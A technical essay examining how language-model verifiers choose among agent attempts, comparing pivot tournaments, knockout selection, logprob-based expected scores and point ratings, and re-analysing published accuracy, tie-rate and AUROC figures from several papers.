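The division in the last step matters because pivots are compared far more often than other candidates. With 20 candidates and three pivots, each pivot is compared with all 19 others, while each non-pivot is compared with only three to five. Without the division, the pivots would have much larger totals. Kwok and colleagues state that dividing by the number of comparisons removes this bias. It corrects for the number of opponents but not for their strength. A pivot's average includes comparisons with all the weak candidates, while a non-pivot's average comes mostly from comparisons with the leaders.

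This can go wrong even when the verifier's scores are fixed and free of noise. Suppose one candidate scores 0.85, three score 0.80 and the other 16 score 0.50. The random ring places the best candidate between two of the 0.80s, and all other neighbors of the 0.80s score 0.50. The best candidate wins both of its comparisons narrowly, for an average preference of 0.51. The 0.80s average 0.53, 0.53 and 0.57 because they faced weaker opponents, so they become the three pivots.

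In the pivot rounds, the best candidate also beats the remaining pivot, but its final average over three comparisons is still 0.51. Each pivot averages 0.56 over 19 comparisons, mainly because it beat sixteen candidates by 0.30. The system therefore selects a pivot, although the best candidate has the highest score, beat all three pivots and would have been selected in a full round robin.

In the example, a random ring has less than a 2% chance of producing this arrangement. The error also does no harm if the selected pivot is a correct solution too, and Kwok and colleagues measured only a small loss of accuracy compared with a full round robin. But the example shows that the final winner will nearly always be a pivot, so the selection depends largely on the ring, where each candidate has only two comparisons. Using more pivots makes it less likely that a good candidate is left out. Another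 remedy would be to use the Bradley–Terry model in the normal way and estimate each candidate's strength from all the results, which accounts for the strength of its opponents.

The ring balances the two positions only for its own comparisons, because the system scores each later pair in just one order. Tomihari and Ichikawa directly compare only their top two candidates, but in both orders.

### What a selection costs

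The paper gives the total number of comparisons as:

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

The first term counts the comparisons in the ring, the second counts those between each non-pivot and each pivot, and the third counts those between pivots. With three pivots, 20 candidates require 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for a full round robin, and 40 candidates require 154, compared with 780. For a fixed number of pivots, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

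The formula gives a maximum because it counts some pairs twice. The ring already compares each of the three pivots with its neighbors, and the algorithm does not repeat those comparisons. This removes four to six comparisons, depending on whether any pivots are neighbors, and leaves 68 to 70. That fits the totals Kwok and colleagues reported for tests with 20 candidates per task, which were 4,723 comparisons with three pivots and 13,111 with a full round robin. A full round robin takes 190 comparisons per task, so 13,111 comparisons correspond to about 69 tasks, and 4,723 comparisons over 69 tasks is about 68 per task. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so the totals probably leave out tasks that did not need a selection, such as those where every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

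Each comparison requires many calls to the verifier. If the system asks about three criteria separately and repeats each question eight times, one pair takes 24 calls. The costs for 20 candidates are then:

| Method | Comparisons | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 190 | 4,560 |
| Pivot tournament, three pivots | at most 74 | at most 1,776 |
| Knockout | 19 | 456 |
| Scoring each candidate separately | none | 480 |

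Each call in the first three rows contains two trajectories. Successful SWE-Gym attempts average 19,000 tokens per trajectory. At that length, the verifier would read about 67 million tokens over 1,776 calls to choose one solution to one task. Running the agent 20 times would produce only about 380,000 tokens of trajectories, although the agent also rereads its own history as it works. A small verifier and discounts for repeated text can reduce the cost considerably, but verification at these settings may still cost more than the attempts.

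A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates several candidates and compares them in pairs, with the winner of each pair going through to the next round. Each match eliminates one candidate, so 20 candidates need only 19 matches. The method works with any model that can compare two answers, even if it doesn't return logprobs. However, one wrong result eliminates a correct candidate for good. In the pivot tournament, a candidate can lose a comparison and recover because its final average includes all its results.

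Much of the compute also goes into giving every pair the same 24 calls, even when the first few already show a clear winner. Tomihari and Ichikawa judge every candidate once on each criterion, then use the remaining calls for the judgements most likely to change the ranking. Kwok and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, using the verifier's uncertainty to set the number of repeats.

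The pivot tournament saves few comparisons when there are only a few candidates. In their main Terminal-Bench V2 experiment, Kwok and colleagues choose among five trajectories per task, which gives 10 pairs in a full round robin. After skipping repeated pairs, the tournament needs seven comparisons with one pivot and eight or nine with two. At 24 calls per comparison, the round robin takes 240 calls and the one-pivot tournament takes 168. Their SWE-Bench Verified experiment has three candidates per task, so the ring alone includes every pair.

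## Whether the expected score does more than break ties

A developer whose verifier returns no logprobs can run it several times and average the ratings. On one rival view, this average contains the same information as the score distribution, and using the probabilities only saves compute. Some researchers already treat the two as interchangeable. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) had language models rate summaries of product reviews from 1 to 5. They used G-Eval's probability-weighted average and estimated the probability of each rating by sampling about 100 outputs per summary. With these estimates as weights, the formula gives the plain mean of the samples. A summary that gets 30 threes, 50 fours and 20 fives scores 3.9 by either calculation.

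A baseline that takes even less compute is to keep the point rating and choose at random when two candidates tie. It needs no extra calls and is right in half of those ties. If the expected score only breaks ties, it should do no better than random choice on them. Published accuracies rarely show directly whether it does better, because many count a tie as an error.

### What averaging removes

Chance affects a verifier's rating at two points. The verifier may write a different analysis each time it runs, and after any given analysis it may draw a different rating. If S is the rating and Z is the analysis, a standard result in statistics splits the variance of the rating accordingly:

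Var(S) = E[Var(S | Z)] + Var(E[S | Z])

The term E[Var(S | Z)], or W, is the average variance of ratings drawn after the same analysis. The term Var(E[S | Z]), or B, is the variance of the expected score across analyses. Reading the score distribution eliminates W and leaves B unchanged.

Suppose a verifier writes a favorable analysis half the time and a critical one the other half. After the favorable analysis it gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 4.4. After the critical one it gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 3.6. W is then 0.24 and B is 0.16. Across fresh runs, a sampled rating has a variance of 0.40 and the expected score has a variance of 0.16.

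Averaging K independent runs divides the remaining variance by K, giving (W + B)/K for drawn ratings and B/K for expected scores. One expected score is therefore as precise as the average of (W + B)/B drawn ratings, or 2.5 in this example. Both averages approach the same value as K grows. If two such candidates have true averages 0.1 apart, ranking the better one higher 95% of the time takes about 216 drawn ratings per candidate, or about 87 expected scores.

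How many samples the probabilities save depends on the verifier. If it gives a rating without writing any analysis, B is zero, and one reading of the distribution replaces any number of samples. If nearly all the probability is on one rating by the end of the analysis, W is close to zero, and reading the distribution saves almost no samples. The reasoning verifiers of Zhang and colleagues seem to be close to this second case, since their averaged probabilities in the worked examples nearly matched the result of counting 32 written verdicts.

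Averaging either ratings or expected scores does not remove bias. If a verifier overlooks the same fault in every analysis, its average score will settle on the wrong value. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from larger K to errors that the repeats share on harder examples.

For averaging ratings to match reading the distribution, the system must also draw each rating at random. The standard judge instead takes the most likely rating, which in the example is 4 after both analyses. Another candidate might get a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4 after every analysis. Its expected score is always 4.4, compared with an average of 4.0 for the first candidate, but its most likely rating is also always 4. The two would therefore tie however many runs were averaged, whereas randomly drawn ratings would eventually separate them. A developer who plans to average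 should sample at a temperature of 1, where a model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, rather than at 0, where it always writes the most likely token.

### One pair of attempts, judged 100 times

In the slow-query task, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same correct and failed attempts 100 times, so the expected score can be compared with breaking ties by coin flip. The last column below is a recalculation that gives half a point for each tie.

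| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher | Right if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

On the same scale of 1 to 5, the expected score was right 13 more times than the point rating with ties broken by a coin flip. If it also ranked the correct attempt higher in the 12 runs that the point rating got right, it was right in 57 of the 88 tied runs. A coin flip would be right in 44 of those on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For this pair, the probabilities contained information that the most likely rating did not about which attempt was better.

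This is the clearest evidence against the view that the expected score only breaks ties. But it comes from 100 judgements of one pair, which Kwok and colleagues chose to illustrate their argument, so it can't show how often the same thing happens with other pairs.

The change from five levels to 20 is less convincing. If both scales were equally good, two sets of 100 runs would still differ by eight or more about one time in five. This is also the paper's only clear test of a finer scale that uses the whole distribution in both cases.

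Repetition would have helped the point rating here, because it never favored the failed attempt. Assuming that it never would, and that the runs are independent, the average of several point ratings ranks the pair correctly as soon as one run separates them. With a coin for any remaining ties, the chance of being right is

1 − 0.88ᴷ / 2

This gives 70% for four runs, 77% for six and 94% for 16. One expected score on the 20-level scale was therefore about as accurate as six point ratings combined. Repeated runs also improve the expected score's accuracy. If the gaps between its scores follow a normal distribution, averaging four expected scores would be right about 93% of the time.

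The point rating's many ties also had a use that the accuracy figures don't measure. The point rating was right all 12 times it didn't tie, whereas the expected score never tied and was wrong in 31 of 100 runs. A judge that leaves difficult pairs undecided might be better for a system that can respond to a tie by running another test.

### The scaling results on Terminal-Bench V2

For evidence from many pairs, Kwok and colleagues randomly sampled 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench V2, produced by several agent systems, and again used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. They varied the number of score tokens, repeats and criteria:

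| What they varied | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens (G) | 73.1% with 1 | 77.5% with 20 |
| Repeats (K) | 74.7% with 1 | 77.5% with 16 |
| Criteria (C) | 75.2–76.4% with any one | 78.3% with all three |

Each figure is a strict pairwise accuracy, so a tie counts as a miss. The discrete judge's tie rate fell from 26.7% with one run to 5.5% with 16 runs, while the expected scores never tied.

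G = 1 most likely means that the system used only the highest-probability letter on the 20-letter scale. Once the code normalizes that letter's probability to 1, the expected score equals the letter's value, so G = 1 is a single rating.

The 73.1% accuracy also appears to come from averaging point ratings from 16 repeats. Kwok and colleagues link the rise from 73.1% to 77.5% to a signal-to-noise measurement that used 16 repeats, and the verifier also reached 77.5% with 16 repeats in the other experiment. A single run is hard to reconcile with the tie rate. With 26.7% of pairs tied, a strict accuracy of 73.1% would mean that the judge was right on practically every pair it separated.

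If this reading is correct, ties account for a good part of the gain. At a tie rate of 5.5%, giving half credit for ties adds 2.75 points, which raises the point rating from 73.1% to about 75.9%. That reduces the expected score's advantage from 4.4 points to between one and two. The advantage could be even smaller. The paper states that one expected score, at 74.7%, "already matches" the discrete judge with 16 repeats. If the judge's accuracy was about 74.7%, half credit would raise it to about 77.5%, the same as the expected score.

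The comparison may also mix the effect of a different scale with the effect of using the expected score instead of a single rating. In an April post that introduced the method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1 to 8 as an example of a standard judge's scale and reported that coarse scoring led to 27% ties. If the discrete judge in the later paper used a scale like that, some of its ties came from having fewer ratings available, and a single rating on the 20-letter scale would have produced fewer ties.

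Running the verifier repeatedly improved results with the expected score by nearly three points. There were no ties to break, so the gain must come from averaging over different analyses, which reduces variance that reading the probabilities doesn't remove. A developer who reads logprobs therefore still benefits from running the verifier more than once.

Using three criteria raised accuracy by about two points over the best single criterion, but only 0.8 points over the 77.5% from the repeats experiment. The two experiments may have used different prompts and numbers of repeats, so the 0.8 is rough. Three criteria also need three times as many calls unless the developer reduces the repeats, and some of their benefit may come from averaging more runs.

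All these differences are small for a sample of this size. Two hundred trajectories average just over two for each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and a usable pair needs one correct and one incorrect trajectory for the same task. An accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about four points with 100 independent pairs and about two with 400. Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, but a difference of one or two points could still easily disappear on another sample.

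### Separation and the signal-to-noise ratio

Kwok and colleagues offer a separate argument that the probabilities improve the scores themselves. For each pair they take the gap between the correct trajectory's score and the incorrect one's, then divide the average gap by its standard deviation across pairs. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means that the correct trajectory is ahead more consistently. With 16 repeats, the ratio rose with the number of score tokens:

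| Score tokens (G) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 0.786 | 78.4% |
| 16 | 0.797 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 0.799 | 78.8% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, so the share of gaps above zero depends only on the ratio. Under that assumption, going from one token to 20 should raise accuracy by about 0.7 points, but the reported gain was 4.4 points.

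Ties are a likely reason for the discrepancy. A tied pair counts as a gap of zero in the ratio, which lowers the average gap a little, but strict accuracy treats it the same as ranking the failed attempt first. The ratio is therefore a fairer measure of whether the expected score better separates correct from incorrect work, and by that measure the improvement is about 3%.

The normal approximation is rough. It predicts 78.8% accuracy for the full distribution, when the actual figure was 77.5%, and it treats gaps between point ratings as continuous, though they can take only certain values. But under this approximation, the ratio would have to rise from about 0.62 to 0.76 to explain the whole gain in accuracy. The paper's argument that accuracy rises with the ratio is reasonable for scores without ties, but the measured change in the ratio is too small to support the claim that better separation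 produced most of the gain.

The absence of ties is not evidence of better judgement. Expected scores are decimal numbers, so two of them will almost never be exactly equal, even when the difference between them is meaningless. Adding a tiny random number to each point rating would also eliminate ties, but the verifier would then be right only half the time, on average, on the pairs that had previously tied.

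Even probabilities can tie in practice. *Auditing the Judge* examined yes-or-no scores from three models on math problems and found that between 68% and 96% of them were close to 0 or 1. These near-extreme scores were not all identical, but many scores repeated exactly. Gemma 3 had only 418 distinct scores in a set of 4,883 records on the MATH benchmark. The paper gives half credit for each exactly tied pair and does not treat scores as tied merely because they are close.

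### GPT-5.5 with and without Gemini's probabilities

The two-stage workaround for models without logprobs gives a better test, because Kwok and colleagues report both the accuracy and the tie rate for each number of repeats. They compare GPT-5.5's own ratings from 1 to 10 with the expected scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash gives after reading GPT-5.5's analysis. They ran each stage 16 times per pair and estimated the results for fewer repeats by repeatedly drawing smaller sets from those runs.

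| Repeats | GPT-5.5 accuracy | GPT-5.5 tie rate | GPT-5.5 with ties split evenly | Gemini expected score after GPT-5.5's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 9.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 78.4% | 5.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Kwok and colleagues conclude that the workaround is better at every budget, by 5.2 points with one run and 2.1 points with 16. The column that splits ties evenly is recalculated from their figures. It assumes that they counted ties as misses, which fits their criterion that the correct trajectory's average score must be strictly higher. With half credit for ties, GPT-5.5's own integer scores are ahead in every row, by at most 0.4 points. That difference is too small to show that the integers are better, but the continuous scores no longer have an advantage.

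When ties count as misses, 16 runs of GPT-5.5 are 4.2 points more accurate than one run, but the gap shrinks to about 1.3 points when ties are split evenly. One run with ties broken by a coin flip (80.4%) is also more accurate than 16 runs with ties counted as misses (79.1%). Much of the apparent benefit of repetition in this experiment therefore came from breaking ties, which a coin flip can do without extra runs.

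GPT-5.5's tie rate fell only to 5.0% after 16 runs. If every pair had the same modest chance of tying in each run, far fewer would still tie after averaging 16 scores. Probably a small group of pairs ties nearly every time, perhaps because GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives both trajectories the top score. Further runs would break few of these ties. A distribution could in principle help with these pairs, but the overall figures don't show whether Gemini did better than chance on them and worse on the others, or did no better than chance on them.

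The experiment does not isolate the effect of using the expected score, because the second stage also changes the scale from 10 levels to 20 and adds a second model, Gemini, which reads the trajectories itself. Gemini might introduce mistakes that cancel out a real benefit from its probabilities, or correct some of GPT-5.5's mistakes and make the probabilities look more useful than they are. A better control would score Gemini's second-stage replies by the most likely letter, split ties evenly, and compare the result with the expected score from the same replies.

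GPT-5.5's analysis clearly helped Gemini. On the same pairs, with one run, Gemini's expected score was right 74.7% of the time using its own analysis and 80.1% using GPT-5.5's. Neither result includes ties, so the 5.4-point gain doesn't depend on the method for counting them. The gain is larger than that from reading the full distribution or from 16 repeats.

### A test outside agent tasks

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on collecting preference data for training language models, compared the expected score with the likeliest rating, using Qwen3-235B as the judge for both. Using the same judge avoids the second model that complicates the GPT-5.5 experiment. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests how well judges score answers, the expected score averaged 0.744 and the likeliest rating 0.698. The difference was larger on a subtask with very similar answers, at 0.833 and 0.729.

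Results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a judge with human annotators, were mixed. The expected score agreed with the annotators in 62.7% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the most likely rating, but its Spearman correlation with the human annotations was slightly lower (0.67 versus 0.70).

These results would make sense if breaking ties accounted for much of the benefit. A measure of agreement may penalize tied scores, while a rank correlation doesn't treat a tie as a complete error. Without tie rates for both methods, this is only one possible explanation. The gain on RewardBench 2 is large enough that the probabilities may also have ranked some similar answers better than chance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the expected score in its main experiments because of these results.

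According to the paper, reading the probabilities of the valid ratings at the score position also avoids parsing failures, which sometimes occurred when the system relied on the judge's generated text. This advantage holds even if the system then uses only the most likely rating.

### When the cost of repeats matters

Kwok and colleagues agree that averaging breaks ties, but they call it "fundamentally limited" for discrete judges and point to the computation it requires. They report that one expected score did as well as an average of 16 point ratings. For two trajectories of 19,000 tokens each, the average length of successful attempts in SWE-Gym, 16 calls would read about 608,000 tokens and one call 38,000. A developer who can make only one call per pair has good reason to use the probabilities if the API provides them, since they take almost no extra computation once the verifier has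 written its analysis.

The saving shrinks when the developer intends to repeat the judgement anyway. At the paper's default settings, each trajectory's score in a pair averages 24 readings. Point ratings averaged over that many readings would rarely tie unless the verifier gave both trajectories the same rating almost every time. The case for a saving is weaker still with the two-stage workaround, which needs two calls for each judgement. Two runs of GPT-5.5 with ties broken by a coin flip were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for one run of the workaround.

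Their reply also doesn't address breaking ties with a coin flip, which requires no extra computation. For the expected score to be worth using as more than a tie-breaker, it has to do better than chance on tied pairs. It did so in the slow-query case, but the aggregate results on Terminal-Bench V2 suggest an advantage of at most one or two points with 16 repeats. The advantage could be larger with a single run, where more than a quarter of the judge's pairs tied, or in other domains, such as the robot videos on which Kwok and colleagues report a much wider gap.

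Breaking ties at random is also useful only for choosing between finished attempts. A system that tracks an agent's progress or rewards it during training needs the size of the scores as well as their order, and a random choice between two equal ratings provides neither.

For selection alone, the choice of verifier can matter more than access to its probabilities. With one run per pair and ties broken by a coin flip, GPT-5.5's integer scores were right about 80.4% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's expected scores were right 74.7% of the time. A developer who chose Gemini because it returns logprobs would have lost more accuracy than the logprobs added, although GPT-5.5 may cost more per call.

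## Whether token probabilities reflect real uncertainty

After a verifier has written three paragraphs about an agent's failure to test its fix, it gives nearly all the probability to "No" because that verdict follows from the analysis, whether or not the analysis is right. If this usually happens, the probabilities at the score position measure how well each token fits the preceding text, and averaging over them adds little to the written rating. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) makes this argument about judges that check facts. It argues that token probabilities reflect how fluently a model generates text, and that agreement between the reasoning and the verdict is a better sign that the verdict is sound.

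### Confident verdicts, right and wrong

Qi and colleagues at the job-search company Indeed built a judge that checks whether a source document supports a piece of text. They prompt the judge to list the claims in the text, mark each one as verified, fabricated or not found, and then apply a fixed rule that the verdict is "No" if any claim is fabricated. The judge returns its analysis and verdict as JSON.

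AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probability of a judge model's verdict token separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, incorrect verdicts tend to have higher probabilities than correct ones.

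The tests used 1,681 news summaries from SummEval, 500 general claims from a benchmark called FEVER and 500 biomedical claims from another called SciFact. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 99.4% to 100% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. The AUROC values, including those for three open Qwen3.5 models, were:

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
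| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.494 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.421 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.479 | not tested |

VERDI ignores the token probabilities and scores the judge's written analysis instead. It uses seven features, including the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict and the share of quotations that appear in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to verdicts already marked right or wrong, combines these features into one confidence score. For GPT-4.1-mini, the score had an AUROC of 0.717, 0.737 and 0.910 on the three benchmarks. It still misses many mistakes. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

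On SummEval, all four judges scored well below an AUROC of 0.5, the value that identical probabilities would give. This suggests that saturation has not removed all the information, although Qi and colleagues argue that it leaves no variance for a correction to use. Reversing the ranking, so that the lowest probability counts as the most trustworthy, would raise Qwen3.5-27B's AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, above the 0.637 that VERDI achieved with the same model. A developer would need labeled examples to discover that the ranking should be reversed, but VERDI needs them too.

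The results on Indeed's own data are very different. For seven checks on generated text, with about 476 examples each, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities had AUROCs from 0.602 to 0.995. On the check for whether the text attributes any claims to the job seeker, the probabilities scored 0.912 and VERDI scored 0.806. The judge was 98.7% accurate on that check, so the 0.912 depends on only about six errors. But the probabilities also scored 0.840 on a check for whether the text mentions relevant skills, where the judge made about 50 errors, and 0.905 on a check for logical plausibility, where it made about 40. The same model can therefore give informative probabilities on one task and useless or misleading ones on another.

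### Trusting a verdict and ranking candidates

These AUROCs measure confidence in whichever verdict the judge gave, so a "Yes" with a probability of 0.99 and a "No" with a probability of 0.99 count as equally confident. A selector uses the probability of "Yes" for every candidate, which would be 0.99 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a judge assesses five candidates, of which only the first is correct:

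| Candidate | Probability of "Yes" | Verdict | Confidence in verdict | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Incorrect | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | No |
| Incorrect | 0.40 | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| Incorrect | 0.20 | No | 0.80 | Yes |

The judge is more confident in its one wrong verdict than in three of its four correct ones, so the AUROC for using its confidence to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones is 0.25, lower than any figure in the previous table. But the judge gives the correct candidate the highest probability of "Yes", so a selector would pick it. This pattern can arise whenever a judge approves more confidently than it rejects and most of its errors are mistaken approvals. That may explain the results on SummEval, although the published figures don't separate approvals from rejections. Qi and colleagues limit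 VERDI to checking claims against evidence and say it doesn't apply to pairwise comparison.

*Auditing the Judge* provides a closer test, because it ranks solutions to math problems by the probability of "Yes". Three open models each solved the problems and then judged their own solutions, giving the verdict without writing an analysis first. Most of the probabilities were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1, but they ranked the solutions much better than the written verdicts did:

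| Judge and benchmark | Probabilities near 0 or 1 | AUROC of written verdict | AUROC of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75% | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 95% | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 89% | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 68% | 0.522 | 0.696 |

AUROC gives half credit for ties, so breaking ties at random could not have produced these gains. The judges with the most saturated probabilities also ranked solutions best. Small differences between probabilities near 1 evidently contained information about which solutions were correct. For example, 0.998 and 0.9999 correspond to odds of about 500 to 1 and 10,000 to 1. However, the solutions being compared answer different problems, so some of the AUROC may come from detecting hard problems, which doesn't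 help to choose among attempts at the same problem.

The same study also found that the probability of the verdict token loses some of the information in the model's internal state, as critics of token probabilities suspect. It trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts whether a solution is correct from the model's internal activations just before the verdict. The probe had a higher AUROC than the probability of "Yes" in five of the six settings, by 0.030 to 0.169. When only 5% of the solutions could be reviewed, using the probe to choose them caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than using the probability of "Yes".

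Training the probe, however, requires access to the model's weights and thousands of labeled solutions. When the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by between 0.040 and 0.270, and the probability of "Yes", which needs no training, did better than the probe in five of six cases. The two benchmarks also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

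*Auditing the Judge* reports an AUROC of 0.873 for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, but Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found practically no correlation between the same model's scores and correctness on that benchmark (−0.019). Zhao got the scores by asking the model a yes-or-no question about its own solutions to 300 problems. The two studies used different prompts, and 63% of the solutions in Zhao's study were correct, compared with about 92% in *Auditing the Judge*. The gap suggests that developers should test their own prompt on labeled data before relying on the probabilities it produces.

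Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes less well calibrated as the model reasons. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. This is weak evidence about verifiers, because Zhao averaged confidence over all the tokens in a step instead of measuring it on a score, and the test of the trend was inconclusive (p = 0.45).

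### Reasoning before the score

If the critics are right, a judge's probabilities should be more useful before it reasons than after. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this on chatbot responses in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), with GPT-4o and three models of seven or eight billion parameters as judges. The judges gave scores from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. They used 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with the better response labeled, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.

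They compared the expected score with the most likely rating and gave half a point for each tie, so their figures already allow for breaking ties with a coin flip. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. These are the accuracies on RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately:

| Judge | No explanation: likeliest rating | No explanation: expected score | Explanation first: likeliest rating | Explanation first: expected score |
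|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The expected score gained between 4.0 and 9.4 points when the judge gave no explanation, but only between 0.3 and 3.4 when it gave one. Explanations also reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the judge committing itself to one line of reasoning. The critics are therefore right that reasoning narrows the distribution and reduces the benefit of using the expected score.

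The expected score also broke ties much better than chance. When GPT-4o scored without explaining, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those. For Llama, 35% of pairs tied, and the expected score was right on 69% of them. Random guessing would be right on half, so the advantage on tied pairs alone should add about 3.7 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Wang and colleagues found that the expected score and the most likely rating had similar accuracy on the remaining pairs, so almost all of the gain came from breaking ties.

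In the experiment closest to LLM-as-a-Verifier's format, the judge saw both responses, wrote an explanation and then gave two scores. Using the expected score instead of the likeliest rating raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.1% on RewardBench and from 86.2% to 86.3% on MT-Bench. Across the four judges, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.8. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which helped the likeliest rating because combining the two results breaks some ties. Still, the small gain fits the one or two points estimated from the Terminal-Bench V2 results for 16 repeats.

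The same experiments suggest that saturation is less severe on a rating scale than in a two-way verdict. When GPT-4o named the better response after an explanation, it was almost completely certain, with an average standard deviation of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it instead scored each response from 1 to 9, the comparable figure was 0.042. VERDI's figures for yes-or-no verdicts therefore probably overstate the problem for a 20-level scale. However, doubt about exact scores doesn't necessarily help to identify the better candidate, because a judge can be sure which response is better and still be unsure how many points each deserves.

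Weaker judges may keep useful probabilities even after reasoning. In another test, Llama judged each pair of responses in both orders, reasoning before each verdict, and could declare a tie. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. Llama often contradicted itself when the responses were swapped, and the probabilities showed which verdict was stronger.

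Wang and colleagues' recommendation that large judges skip the explanation may not suit agent work. They tested brief explanations of chatbot responses, with one prompt for each format, and did not average over several explanations. On math problems, Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning made verifiers far more accurate. GPT-5.5's analysis of agent trajectories also improved Gemini's scores more than using the full distribution did. When a verifier has to find one bad command in 19,000 tokens, the analysis probably helps more than a broad distribution.

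They also tried scores that use more of the distribution's shape. Their risk-averse mean subtracts a measure of how far the ratings could fall below the average:

risk-averse mean = E[X] − √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²]

A certain rating of 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 have the same expected score, but the risk-averse mean is 3 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. On RewardBench, without explanations, using the risk-averse mean instead of the expected score raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

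### Flattening a saturated distribution

If nearly all the probability is on one rating, a developer can spread it out afterward by dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before softmax, as Kadavath and colleagues did to improve calibration. Dividing the logprobs has the same effect, because they differ from the logits only by a constant that cancels out.

Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, had open models rate the SummEval summaries by choosing a letter from A to E. At temperatures of 1 or below, the expected score was almost the same as the most likely rating, because the models gave the chosen letter nearly 100% of the probability. Zawistowski therefore used a temperature of 10. The correlation between the models' scores and human ratings of relevance rose from 0.457 to 0.555 for Mixtral, the largest model tested, and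 from 0.064 to 0.284 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

Much of Mistral's gain seems to come from correcting a bias towards certain answer positions. When Zawistowski also ran the prompt with the options in reverse order and averaged the two scores, the correlation for the most likely rating rose from 0.064 to 0.245 without any flattening. The correlation for the flattened expected score rose only from 0.284 to 0.295. The correction therefore shrank the expected score's advantage from 0.220 to 0.050.

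Better correlation also doesn't guarantee better selection. Suppose the most likely rating for two summaries is 4. The first has a logprob of −7 for a rating of 5 and −9 for a rating of 3, and the second has these two values the other way round. Ignoring the other ratings, their expected scores are:

| Temperature | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0008 | 3.9992 |
| 10 | 4.047 | 3.953 |

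The first summary scores higher at both temperatures, so a selector would choose it either way. The correlation Zawistowski used depends on the size of the differences as well as their order, so it can improve merely because flattening the distribution makes the differences larger.

Flattening the distribution could matter more for a verifier that averages several replies. Without it, one reply that changes the most likely rating by a full point will outweigh many replies with differences of 0.001. Flattening can also change how candidates rank, so a developer should use labeled examples to choose the temperature.

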